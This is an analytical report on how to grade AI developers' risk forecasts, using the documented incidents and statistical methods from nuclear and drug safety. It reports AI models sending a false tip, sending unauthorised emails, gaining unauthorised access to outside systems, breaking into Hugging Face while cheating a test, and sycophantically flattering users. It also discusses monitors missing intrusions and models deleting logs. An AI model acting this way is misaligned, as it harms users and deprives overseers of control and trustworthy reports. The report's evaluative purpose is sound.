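In Haiku 4.5's October 2025 system card, Anthropic said the model achieved "our strongest safety performance to date" on automated behaviour tests, in which another model generates the situations and the user's messages. The tests included a score for "unexpected initiative", which Anthropic defined as "high-impact unsolicited actions". A false witness statement arguably fits that definition, so Anthropic had named the harm in a broad sense. Its main claim was comparative, so Haiku 4.5 could send a false tip and still be safer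 than its predecessors. Anthropic also warned that the results were less trustworthy because the model's output included explicit suspicions of being tested in about 9% of the 830 transcripts.

But a reader of the card couldn't have learned how often to expect such actions, because Anthropic averaged each score over all scenarios, including those in which the behaviour could hardly arise. Anthropic itself noted that the absolute values were not generally informative. It also considered it "very unlikely" that the model's awareness of being tested was hiding urgent problems, though it is debatable whether one false tip counts as an urgent problem.

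Anthropic gave Haiku 4.5 a lighter assessment than its larger models because it was less capable. That makes sense for catastrophic risks, which may require rare abilities, but less sense for everyday misbehaviour. Filling in a web form takes little skill, and a small model could do it many times at low cost.

Anthropic's company-wide statement from the same month doesn't help a grader. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) puts the risk of misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe at "very low, but not fully negligible". The report covers models deployed as of summer 2025, before Haiku 4.5 existed, and a false tip is far less serious than the catastrophes it considers.

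Later statements about other Claude models came closer. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had sent emails without permission, according to NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception*. In a risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic disclosed the model's willingness to take misaligned actions to complete tasks. Anthropic also monitored how often the model got around restrictions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, an unofficial digest of the Mythos Preview system card, puts the rate at less than 0.01% of outputs.

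The figure describes only one model's past behaviour. If Anthropic had forecast that the rate would stay below that ceiling in later internal use, a grader could have checked the forecast by counting outputs and violations. Haiku 4.5's card should not get credit for warnings that Anthropic published months later about different models.

In September 2026, Anthropic acknowledged a more serious failure when it assessed four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. It had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards, but conceded that its pre-release auditing "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Anthropic had named the type of harm but underestimated how severe it could be, and a grader who checks only whether a harm was named would miss that error.

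The September assessment also corrected Anthropic's first account. In July the company had called three of the incidents closer to operational failures, because the models' written reasoning described their situation as a simulation. It later concluded that it had trusted those statements too much. OpenAI also revised its account of the Hugging Face intrusion within five weeks. Grading from the companies' July accounts would have been too hard on GPT-5.6 Sol and too easy on Claude.

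### A harm that nobody forecast

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The release note mentioned only subtle changes to make the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The new version was sycophantic, flattering users and agreeing with them too readily, even when they described bad ideas or were angry. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after its release.

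In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI said that its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no release test tracked sycophancy, and the company gave more weight to the favourable numbers.

OpenAI made no false claim about sycophancy, and it reversed the update quickly. But the harm was foreseeable, since OpenAI had already published rules against sycophancy for its models. It had not made avoiding it a condition of release.

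A grader who checks only published claims would find no error here, because no claim was published. The incident should still count as a miss, as a tornado would on a day when Finley forecast none, because otherwise developers could improve their records by publishing fewer claims.

Developers can forecast how often they will be surprised, even though they can't name every harm in advance. Before releasing an update, a developer could state the probability that it will withdraw the update within 30 days because of behaviour its tests did not measure. Users usually notice when a company withdraws an update, so the outcome would be fairly easy to check. Williams and colleagues made a related prediction for GPT-5.4 by setting a ceiling on new kinds of misaligned behaviour.

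### The four cases compared

| Case | Harm named? | Direction right? | Size stated? | Event within scope? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Files deleted by GPT-5.6 Sol | Yes | Probably | No, only "low" | Yes |
| Hugging Face intrusion | Partly | Too reassuring about OpenAI's models as a whole | No | No for the main model; partly for Sol |
| False tip by Claude Haiku 4.5 | Only in a broad category | Can't tell from one event | Test scores, but no rate of use | Unclear, since it happened inside Anthropic |
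| Sycophantic GPT-4o | No | No forecast | No | No statement to apply |

Scoring the statements by their number of "yes" answers would be a mistake. Naming a harm takes little effort, because a developer can copy a long list of dangers into every card. Stating the harm's size is harder, and neither the GPT-5.6 card nor the Haiku 4.5 card gave a size that a grader could use for these events. Scope matters most when a statement is reassuring. For example, OpenAI's claim about hardened targets was defensible for two models but gave outsiders the wrong impression of what was happening at the company.

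### Do developers name the harms that occur?

A much larger comparison covers thousands of smaller developers. In *The AI Model Risk Catalog*, Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues (2025) analysed about 460,000 model cards from Hugging Face. They used GPT-4o to extract each mention of a risk, then removed duplicates, partly by hand. This left 2,863 distinct risks, such as poor performance in certain dialects.

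The researchers compared these warnings with 869 incidents from the AI Incident Database. They used GPT-4o to sort the warnings and incidents into seven categories. It classified each item three times, and the researchers kept a category only if it came up at least twice. In a check of 50 risks from the cards, its labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

| Type of harm | Share of developers' risk mentions | Share of recorded incidents |
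|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 44% | 27% |
| System failures and limitations | 37% | 24% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 13% |
| Malicious use | 4% | 22% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human control | 0.6% | 2% |

The largest gap is in malicious use, which includes fraud and scams. Those two alone make up 15% of the incidents. Academic and industry researchers did better on malicious use, which accounts for 17% of the risks in their published frameworks. But only 6% of their listed risks involve misinformation, a smaller share than in the developers' statements. Another 18% involve social, economic and environmental harm, which makes up 4% of incidents. Rao and colleagues defend this emphasis, arguing that such harms take longer to appear and are less likely to make the news.

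The gap in malicious use seems real, but the percentages overstate how completely developers overlooked it. They are shares of all mentions, so a developer who adds three warnings about bias lowers the share for fraud without removing any warning about fraud. The total of 37,401 mentions also includes duplicates, so if thousands of developers copied a paragraph about bias from one popular model, each copy would count. Malicious use makes up 4% of that total, which is still about 1,500 mentions.

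The researchers also did not match incidents to the models that caused them. One incident involved a warehouse robot that punctured a can of bear spray and injured workers, which a language model's card could not have been expected to warn about. A close match between the two columns would have shown that developers worry about the right types of harm, but not that anyone had predicted a particular incident.

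Vague wording in the cards is another obstacle. One developer warned that a video model "outputs realistic faces", which could refer to a scam, a fake political speech or a harmless film. Others wrote that their model "makes mistakes" or "generates confusion". Such phrases help to fill a category but would get little credit under the four questions above. Rao and colleagues recommend that every risk description state at least the situation in which the harm might occur. That would help with scope, but a grader would still need a rate.

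### Why these cases give no hit rate

Developers clearly named the harm in one of the four cases, but that fraction would mean very little as a score, because cases were included only if something went wrong.

Applied to Finley's forecasts, such a selection would include only the tornadoes that occurred. It would show that he had forecast 55% of them but leave out his 72 false alarms.

Suppose two AI developers each had ten incidents and had warned of eight of them. The first developer issued 10 warnings in all and the second issued 1,000. Both score 80% if they are graded on the share of incidents they warned of. But 80% of the first developer's warnings came true, compared with 0.8% of the second's, and only the first developer's warnings helped users know what to prepare for.

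Finding statements through incidents makes reassuring ones look less reliable than they are. If a developer makes 100 claims that its models can't do something and events contradict two of them, hardly anyone will write about the other 98. A collection of incidents would then include only the two false claims.

The four cases show ways a statement can fail, such as a scope that leaves out internal models. They can't show what share of incidents developers warn about. They are famous incidents, mostly from two companies that publish unusually long system cards, and at least one attracted interest partly because the developer had issued a warning.

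Calculating an incident rate requires counting the uneventful cases too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran a cybersecurity exercise 43 times with Claude Mythos 5, and that the model took actions beyond the exercise's intended scope in nine runs, or 21%. Allowing for chance, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 11% and 35%. This rate applies only to that exercise, in which the model had internet access and no cyber safeguards. The most alarming transcript alone would not show whether the model did this in every run or once in a thousand.

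An incident rate can depend heavily on which cases are counted. When Anthropic first looked for unauthorised access in its cybersecurity tests, it searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents involving six runs of a model, or about 4 runs per 100,000. In August it found a fourth incident, a single run, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found the same four incidents and no others as severe. Seven runs in 481 million is about 1.5 per 100 million. The second rate is almost 3,000 times lower, mainly because most of the added transcripts had nothing to do with hacking. A developer that could choose between these figures after an incident would have a reason to choose the lower one, so the resolution rule should define in advance which cases count as exposure.

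A grader with limited time could use a case-control study, a method from epidemiology, to compare releases that led to a certain kind of incident with similar releases that didn't. Suppose the incident is data loss, and 8 of 10 system cards in the first group included a warning about it. If 8 of 10 in the second group did too, the warnings were uninformative. If only 2 of 10 did, the odds of a warning were 16 times higher in the first group, which would be good evidence that developers could tell risky releases from safe ones. But the grader couldn't use this comparison to calculate the share of warnings that came true, because the grader chose how many incident-free releases to include.

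To find that share, the grader has to list every risk claim in a set of statements, such as all the system cards that the large developers publish in a year, before checking the news. The grader then looks for the outcome of each claim. Most of that work will go into claims that nobody has had a reason to look up.

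## Can forecasts of rare catastrophes be graded?

Even if graders checked every claim in a year's system cards, they couldn't grade the most serious ones, because the catastrophes those claims concern will probably not happen that year. A developer that puts the chance of a disaster at 0.1% per release and one that puts it at 1% will both usually see no disaster. Graders can partly compensate by extrapolating from small samples, breaking the catastrophe into steps, scoring near misses, or pooling the records of many releases. Each method substitutes an assumption for the missing outcomes, and that assumption is weakest when a new model can do something earlier ones couldn't.

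### How little a clean record says

If each release has a probability p of causing a disaster, and releases are independent, the chance that n of them pass without one is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%. For large n, the bound is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 releases without a disaster show only that the risk is probably below 1% per release. After 20 releases without a disaster, the risk could still be as high as about 14%.

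Telling two low forecasts apart takes just as long. If one forecast puts the risk per release at 0.1% and another puts it at 1%, a release without a disaster is 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, times as probable under the lower forecast. Each such release therefore separates their log scores by only about 0.009. The record would need about 330 of them (ln 20 / 0.00905) to be 20 times as probable under the lower forecast, which would take a developer with ten releases a year 33 years. One disaster in that time would be ten times as probable under the higher forecast, which would cancel out the evidence from about 250 releases without one.

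Counting conversations instead of releases gives far more trials, but still not enough for very rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million, but would occur about 100 times in a billion. For the same reason, Williams and colleagues could not set a much lower ceiling on new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4.

Nuclear regulators have the same problem. American reactors have run for about 3,840 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year) without a large early release, meaning a large release of radioactivity before emergency measures take effect. The 3/n rule gives an upper bound of about 8 in 10,000 per reactor-year. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking*, Siu, Stutzke and colleagues (2016) combined the same record with a mathematical starting assumption and got a 90% range from 2 in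 a billion to 1 in 10,000. They warn that the assumption heavily influences the result, so a grader who used such a range would mostly be comparing the forecast with that assumption.

### Extrapolating from small samples

A model that refuses a harmful request a hundred times may still comply on the thousandth try. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe a way to predict failures that nobody has seen yet. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model gives a harmful reply, which they call the elicitation probability. Most are tiny, but the largest tend to grow in a regular way as the number of queries increases.

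The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima such as the worst flood in a century. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues assume that −ln Q(n) shrinks by the same factor whenever n grows tenfold, and they estimate that factor from the ten highest values in the sample. Suppose that one test query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶ and one in 1,000 above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, so it should shrink to about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The most dangerous of 100,000 queries should then get a harmful reply about 1.7% of the time.

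To test the method, the researchers had a model write 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72% across all settings. Anthropic's plain-language summary, *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, gives only the 86% figure.

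The average error across all settings was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50. If 72% of the forecasts missed by less than one order, the others must have missed by at least 3.5 orders on average. Many of those larger errors were probably differences between two very small probabilities, since the average absolute error was below 0.02, but such differences matter when a model answers billions of queries. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores, so they were less likely to give false reassurance.

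Measuring elicitation probabilities by brute force takes many samples. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) reduce the number with importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make an unsafe version, collect its harmful replies, and weight each one by how much less probable it is in the original model. If a reply is 1,000 times less likely in the original, it counts as a thousandth of a case. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than brute force, and could estimate a probability of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

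Their results also show that asking a model only once can understate the risk. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful replies to 1.6% of 313 harmful queries when asked once, but to 74% of them at least once in 10,000 tries. Innocent rewording of one query about spreading xenophobia raised the estimated probability of a harmful reply from another model, Phi-4, from about 1 in a million to 19%.

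Angell and colleagues then accurately forecast the worst case among 70% of 7,725 reworded queries from the other 30%. This was an easy test, because the larger group was little more than twice the size of the smaller and a random split puts rewordings of the same question in both. The method also needs access to the model's internals, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) need only the model's replies, and they tested GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long answers. But their prompts are artificial, and they caution that their probabilities don't estimate how often the behaviour occurs in real use.

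These methods are useful to graders because they replace an event that may never happen with a number they can measure. A developer could forecast the highest elicitation probability among a million real queries, and an auditor could check the forecast after release. However, the forecast would cover only harmful replies, not whether anyone used them to cause a disaster.

All the extrapolations assume that future queries resemble the tested ones and that the trend continues. Jones and colleagues tested the trend over at most about three orders of magnitude, while popular models receive billions of queries a day. They also note that attackers adapt and that users find new uses for more capable models. If a new model is the first that can run a company's network unaided, people will give it tasks unlike any in the old sample, and the old trend won't apply to those tasks.

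### Breaking a catastrophe into steps

When engineers need to know the probability of a disaster before one has happened, they often estimate it from the events that would have to precede it. The nuclear industry has used this method, called probabilistic risk assessment, since the 1970s. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) recommends a similar approach for AI, in which developers map the paths from a hazard to a harm and then estimate the likelihood and severity of each.

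Suppose a developer considers how one of its agents might cause a long power cut. It puts the chance that an agent attempts an unauthorised intrusion within a year at 50%, the chance that its monitor misses the attempt at 5%, the chance that the agent then reaches a power company's control systems at 2%, and the chance that engineers can't restore power within a day at 10%. Multiplying these gives 1 in 20,000. Nobody could grade that figure in a lifetime, but an auditor could grade the monitor within weeks by staging a few hundred intrusion attempts. Past power cuts would provide evidence about how quickly engineers restore power.

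Each step's probability has to assume that the earlier steps have happened. If the monitor misses 5% of clumsy attempts but 50% of those by an agent skilled enough to reach the control systems, the true risk is up to ten times higher than an estimate based on the 5% figure. Touzet and colleagues find that published AI estimates tend to neglect such dependencies.

The nuclear industry offers the best test of whether the multiplied figure can be trusted. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates of how often an accident would seriously damage the core at 61 American reactors. The estimates ranged from about 4 to 100 accidents per million reactor-years, with an average of about 50. Estimates based on actual accidents worldwide are higher, from 100 to 2,000 per million reactor-years. The table shows how surprising the worldwide accident record would be if the American average were right everywhere.

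| Record | Accidents | Reactor-years | Accidents expected | Chance of at least this many |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World, with Fukushima as three accidents | 6 | 15,400 | 0.77 | 0.015% |
| World, with Fukushima as one accident | 4 | 15,400 | 0.77 | 0.8% |
| American light-water reactors | 1 | 3,840 | 0.19 | 17% |

The worldwide record is strong evidence against applying the American average to all reactors. But Siu and colleagues, who worked for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), object that reactors elsewhere differ in design, location and regulation. The American record, in which the only accident is Three Mile Island in 1979, is compatible with the average. Most of the 61 estimates were made decades after that accident, but the industry's first large study gave a similar average in 1975. So thousands of reactor-years have neither confirmed nor refuted the American prediction.

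Forecasts of the individual steps have matched experience better. When the NRC compared predicted reliability with operating experience for five types of safety system, the two agreed reasonably well for four, and there was too little data to judge the fifth. This is encouraging for grading by steps, but the total can still be wrong if the assessors left out a path to disaster. After Fukushima, critics complained that no assessment had predicted what happened there. Siu and colleagues acknowledge that analysts typically don't quantify the risk from such omissions.

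Omissions are likely to be a bigger problem for AI. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, point out that engineers can divide a power grid, but not a neural network, into parts with known failure rates. They therefore recommend broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, instead of exact probabilities. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) adds that experts dispute the structure of catastrophic scenarios as well as the numbers.

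This remedy depends on a nearly complete list of paths and on probabilities for each step that still apply. A new ability can make the list incomplete and the probabilities outdated. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to cheat on a test, so an assessment that covered only malicious users would have missed that path, however accurate its figures were. A more capable model may also be better at several steps at once, such as finding a flaw, hiding from the monitor and resisting repairs.

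### Scoring near misses

Near misses can provide evidence about a catastrophe years before it happens. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has scored them since 1979. For each serious malfunction, its analysts take what went wrong as given and calculate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed, resulting in core damage. The event counts as a precursor if that probability is high enough, now generally at least one in a million.

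Sattison (2004), in *Nuclear Accident Precursor Assessment*, recounts that the first analysis examined about 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors, which together implied 2.3 accidents with severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. That rate was about 46 times the average in the 1975 study. The American record since then is one accident in 3,840 reactor-years, which lies between the two figures. It doesn't show which was closer for the 1970s, because the industry made many changes after Three Mile Island, but the precursors were an early reason to doubt the 1975 study's figure. NRC (1998) made this kind of check routine by comparing a yearly index of precursor risk with the plants' own predictions.

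*U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report* (Hunter, 2025) lists 74 precursors between 2015 and 2024, two of which account for about 65% of the total risk. A simple count of these near misses would have been much less informative than weighting each by its risk. A few events could also dominate the risk in AI. Suppose a developer forecasts a 0.1% chance of a catastrophic intrusion in a year and then has twelve near misses that year. Reviewers judge that ten had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming catastrophic and two had a 1 in 50 chance. The expected number of catastrophes is 0.001 + 0.04 = 0.041, about 41 times the forecast, and nearly all of it comes from the two more serious near misses.

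These figures are only as accurate as the probabilities the reviewers assign. A nuclear analyst can look up how often emergency generators fail to start, but nobody has comparable data on how often an agent that leaves its sandbox would go on to do serious damage. The reviewers would have to estimate the probability, preferably before learning the developer's forecast.

The NRC also had better reports to work with. The law requires American reactor operators to report malfunctions, and inspectors are permanently on site, so Sattison considers compliance "virtually absolute". AI developers do not have to report near misses to American federal agencies, so a grader might see only those they choose to disclose.

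Companies can also draw the wrong lesson from near misses. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) compares AI companies with the organisations behind the Challenger space shuttle, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX. Deviance becomes normal when people repeatedly exceed a safety limit, nothing bad happens, and they stop treating the limit as important. Scoring each breach by what could have happened makes it harder to dismiss the limit.

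Near misses are useful only if visible warning signs usually precede catastrophes. A model that can delete its logs might leave no trace of its early attempts. Another model might have an ability so new that its first failure is the catastrophe.

### Pooling releases

A single developer will not make 330 comparable releases, but the whole industry might. If eleven developers each made 30, a grader could pool them and judge a forecast about the average release. This works only if the releases are independent and exchangeable, meaning similar enough for one to stand in for another.

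Models from different companies share many causes of failure. Developers use similar training methods and some of the same data and software, and a jailbreak that works on one model may work on others. Suppose the 330 releases belong to 22 generations of 15 models, and each generation has a 1% chance of a shared flaw that makes all 15 fail. Each release still has a 1% risk, but the grader has only 22 independent trials. A clean record is then about 1.2 times as probable if the risk is 0.1% as it is if the risk is 1%. If all 330 releases were independent, it would be about 20 times as probable.

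One estimate in Siu and colleagues' review counts the three reactors damaged at Fukushima as three accidents in 1,900 reactor-years for plants of that general type, or about 16 per 10,000 reactor-years. But a single tsunami struck all three, and counting them as one accident lowers the estimate to about 5 per 10,000. It is also doubtful that these plants are exchangeable, since predicted risk varies about twentyfold even among American boiling-water reactors, the type used at Fukushima.

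The oldest AI releases are often the least relevant to a forecast about a new one. The fact that hundreds of models unable to attack a well-defended network caused no harm is almost no evidence about the first model that can. OpenAI put GPT-6 Astra in the category of models that can and GPT-5.6 Sol below it, so a grader shouldn't use Sol's record to support a low forecast for Astra. It would be more sensible to pool only the models with the new ability, but at first there may be only one.

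### Judging a forecast when no outcome arrives

A grader can still examine the reasoning behind a forecast that events haven't tested. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) describes how engineers in other dangerous industries identify hazards, assess and control the risks, and make a written case for safety. A grader can check whether an AI developer did the same, whether its evidence supports each step, and whether it stated what would change its mind. Checking whether the developer considered the right hazards is harder, because the field has no settled list.

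Comparing a developer's forecasts with each other can reveal some errors. A developer that puts the chance of any AI-caused catastrophe at 0.1% and the chance of an AI-assisted pandemic at 0.5% has contradicted itself if a pandemic counts as a catastrophe. A forecast that stays the same after a model gains a dangerous ability needs an explanation, such as a new safeguard.

The other test is agreement with independent forecasters. A grader could give several groups the same evidence and ask each for a probability before showing it the other groups' answers or the developer's. If the developer says 1 in 10,000 and five groups say between 1 in 200 and 1 in 50, the developer should have to explain the difference. The developer should seal its forecast first so that it can't copy the groups' average.

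The grader could favour forecasters who have done well on questions with known answers, such as the rate of common failures. This assumes that skill at predicting common failures carries over to catastrophes, and a record with no catastrophes can't confirm that. Agreement between groups is also weak evidence if they all rely on the developer's tests or overlook the same path to catastrophe. At least one group should therefore work out its own scenarios before reading the developer's, and the grader should publish the reasons for any large disagreement alongside the forecasts.

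## Can slow, diffuse harms be traced to an AI release?

Some everyday harms are hard to grade because they are already common, so nobody can pick out the cases that an AI model added. People became lonely, lost skills, stopped trusting the news and failed to find work long before chatbots existed. If a new model makes any of these a little more frequent, no single event marks the change, and incident databases, which record individual events, will mostly miss it.

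These harms also build slowly. A doctor who lets software read every scan may take years to lose the ability to read one alone, and by then the hospital will have changed models several times. Many people use more than one assistant, which makes it hard to attribute a harm to any one of them. There is also no unaffected group for comparison, since even people who have never used a chatbot may compete for jobs with people who have.

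A grader has to separate whether the release raised the rate of harm in a population, which is what a risk statement would normally predict, from whether it caused a particular person's harm, which is what a court usually has to decide. A release can raise the rate of harm in a population even if it probably didn't cause any given person's harm.

### Extra cases and individual cases

Suppose an illness affects 10 in 100,000 people a year, but 13 in 100,000 among the users of a chatbot. The relative risk, RR, is 13/10, or 1.3. If the chatbot has 100 million users, 13,000 of them fall ill each year instead of 10,000. The 3,000 extra cases are a serious harm. Yet they make up only 23% of the 13,000, so if nothing distinguishes one case from another, each patient's illness probably had another cause. The general formula is

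probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

The estimated probability that a product caused a person's illness exceeds 50% only when the relative risk is above 2. For this reason, some American courts have looked for a doubled risk when plaintiffs rely on statistics to show that a product more likely than not made them ill.

The formula makes assumptions that could easily be false for a chatbot. One is that the relative risk reflects cause and effect. If people who are already unwell turn to chatbots for company, users will have a higher rate of illness even if the chatbot has no effect on their health.

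It also treats every case as typical. Suppose 100 people would have fallen ill without the chatbot, including 10 with a history of psychosis. If the chatbot quadruples the risk for people with that history and doesn't affect anyone else, the total rises from 100 to 130, so the relative risk is again 1.3. But the probability of causation is 75% for the 40 patients with a history of psychosis and zero for the other 90.

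Finally, the formula assumes that the chatbot never protects anyone. If it prevents 30 of the original 100 cases and causes 60 new ones, the total is still 130, but the chatbot caused 46% of them. Such a mix is realistic. *The AI Amplifier Effect* (2026), which draws on interviews with 30 people in romantic relationships with AI companions, argues that the same system can push different users in opposite directions. A chatbot might also bring forward a breakdown that would have come a year later, contributing to the case without changing the long-run total. Both effects make the true probability higher than the formula's, so 23% is best read as a minimum for the average case, if the relative risk is right.

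### Methods from drug safety

Drug regulators face both questions whenever a patient falls ill after taking a medicine. For individual cases, they often use a causality scale such as the Naranjo scale, published in 1981, which scores the answers to ten questions. These include whether the reaction began after the patient took the drug, whether it faded when the patient stopped and returned when the patient started again, and whether something else could explain it. A total of 9 or more means the drug is a "definite" cause, 5 to 8 "probable", 1 to 4 "possible", and anything lower "doubtful".

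Suppose raters use a point scale to judge whether a chatbot caused a man's delusions. The case scores 2 points because the delusions began after months of heavy use, and 1 point because he recovered after he stopped. If nothing else could explain the delusions, the case scores 2 more points, and the total of 5 makes the chatbot a "probable" cause. If he has an illness that could have produced them, the case loses a point instead, and the total of 2 makes the chatbot only a "possible" cause. Raters have to explain their judgement when they use the scale, but its labels don't correspond to known probabilities. The scale is also of little use for suicide, because nobody can observe a recovery or a second exposure.

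Regulators look for patterns across many reports by measuring disproportionality, which is whether a complaint makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. If 60 of 2,000 complaints about one chatbot mention delusions (3%), compared with 100 of 10,000 complaints about other assistants (1%), the ratio of the two shares, called the proportional reporting ratio, is 3. Drug-safety analysts commonly investigate when this ratio is at least 2, there are at least three cases, and a statistical test suggests that the difference isn't due to chance.

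This method doesn't require usage figures, which outsiders rarely have. But the ratio is based on shares of complaints rather than on risk, so one widely reported lawsuit could raise it. A harm that all chatbots cause equally would produce a ratio of 1 and go unnoticed. The method also needs reports that describe events consistently, and Matias and Zhang point out that no standards exist for AI incidents. A high ratio is therefore a reason to start a study but shouldn't decide a grade.

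Once studies exist, epidemiologists often judge them using nine considerations that the English statistician Austin Bradford Hill set out in 1965. He asked how strong an association is, whether different studies find it, whether it is specific to one cause and one outcome, whether the cause came first, and whether more exposure brings more harm. He also considered plausibility, agreement with other knowledge, experiments, and analogies with known causes. Only the order in time is indispensable, and Bradford Hill didn't intend the list as a checklist. Specificity helps little with loneliness or unemployment, which have many causes. A link between heavier use and greater harm can also mislead, because people who are already lonely may chat for longer.

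### Comparing groups, and how large they must be

The most direct way to measure a population effect is to follow a cohort, which means recording a group of people's exposure and health over time. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have measured, such as age and earlier illness.

For rare outcomes, the study must be enormous. To compare two groups with yearly rates r₁ and r₂, the number of person-years needed in each group is about

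7.85 × (r₁ + r₂) / (r₁ − r₂)².

If a chatbot raises the rate of an outcome by 20%, from 10 to 12 cases per 100,000 people a year, a study needs about 4.3 million person-years in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. That is enough for roughly 430 cases in the comparison group and 520 among the chatbot's users. If half the comparison group uses a rival chatbot with the same effect, that group's rate rises to 11 per 100,000, and the study needs about 18 million person-years per group. Detecting a rise from 10% to 12% in a common outcome takes only about 4,000 people per group, followed for a year.

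A popular chatbot has enough users for even the largest of these studies. The obstacles are linking use to medical records with people's consent and finding a credible comparison group. A staggered rollout, launching a product in some places before others, can help with the comparison. Suppose a companion feature reaches some American states a year early, and severe loneliness rises from 8% to 10% of adults there and from 7% to 8% in the other states. Subtracting the 1-point rise from the 2-point rise, a method called difference-in-differences, leaves 1 point attributed to the feature.

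This method assumes that, without the feature, loneliness would have risen equally in both sets of states. Researchers can check whether it did so in earlier years, although that doesn't guarantee that the pattern would have continued. If the launch has many stages, they should compare each new set of states with states that don't have the feature yet. Comparing them with states that already have it can distort the result, and even reverse its sign, if the effect grows over time.

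Random assignment removes the need to assume that the groups would have changed equally. A developer can't ethically assign people to a harm it expects, but it could delay a feature or add a safeguard for a randomly chosen half of its users. Such trials work well for common outcomes like mood, but they need millions of people to study rare ones, as any other study would.

### Chatbots and mental health

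The trials so far have been small and short. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), Fang, Liu and colleagues at MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned 981 adults to one of nine combinations of text or voice and conversation topic. The participants used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. Those who spent more time with it were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable at the end, after adjusting for their starting levels.

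The trial's evidence that heavier use causes loneliness is weaker than its randomised design suggests. The researchers assigned the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk, so loneliness could have caused the heavier use. Average loneliness fell during the study, but the trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that the season or holidays could explain the fall. The trial was also far too small to detect rare outcomes. It covered about 75 person-years, in which an outcome with a rate of 10 per 100,000 person-years would occur 0.008 times on average.

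Another trial did include people without a chatbot. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compares the companion app Replika with games over three weeks. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarizes what appears to be the same trial, a preregistered 21-day study in which 183 people either chatted with a companion or played word games. It reports no overall effect on loneliness or human relationships, and that four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the chatbot. However, with about 90 people in each group, a trial has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least 0.4 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a modest effect.

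*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) gives a much more precise estimate for a different question. People talked for a month to AI that either sought or avoided a relationship with them. The relationship-seeking version improved their mood in the moment, though the benefit shrank with repeated sessions. Its estimated effect on emotional health was zero, with an uncertainty range of 0.05 standard deviations either way. This is good evidence against a meaningful average difference in emotional health between the two designs over a month, but it doesn't show how either compares with no AI.

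Over a longer period, the results look worse for AI companions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, and followed up about a year later. Sustained use for companionship predicted lower well-being, through less contact with other people. But only 439 people, or 37%, completed the second survey. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, which requires assumptions about why the others dropped out. People whose lives were getting worse might have been less likely to answer, or might have stayed with the app and been easier to reach.

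Developers' own figures cover far more people. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's roughly 800 million weekly users, or about 1.2 million people, had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. These figures estimate how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it helped them. About 5% of American adults report serious thoughts of suicide in a given year, so a product used this widely would have many such users even if it had no effect on them.

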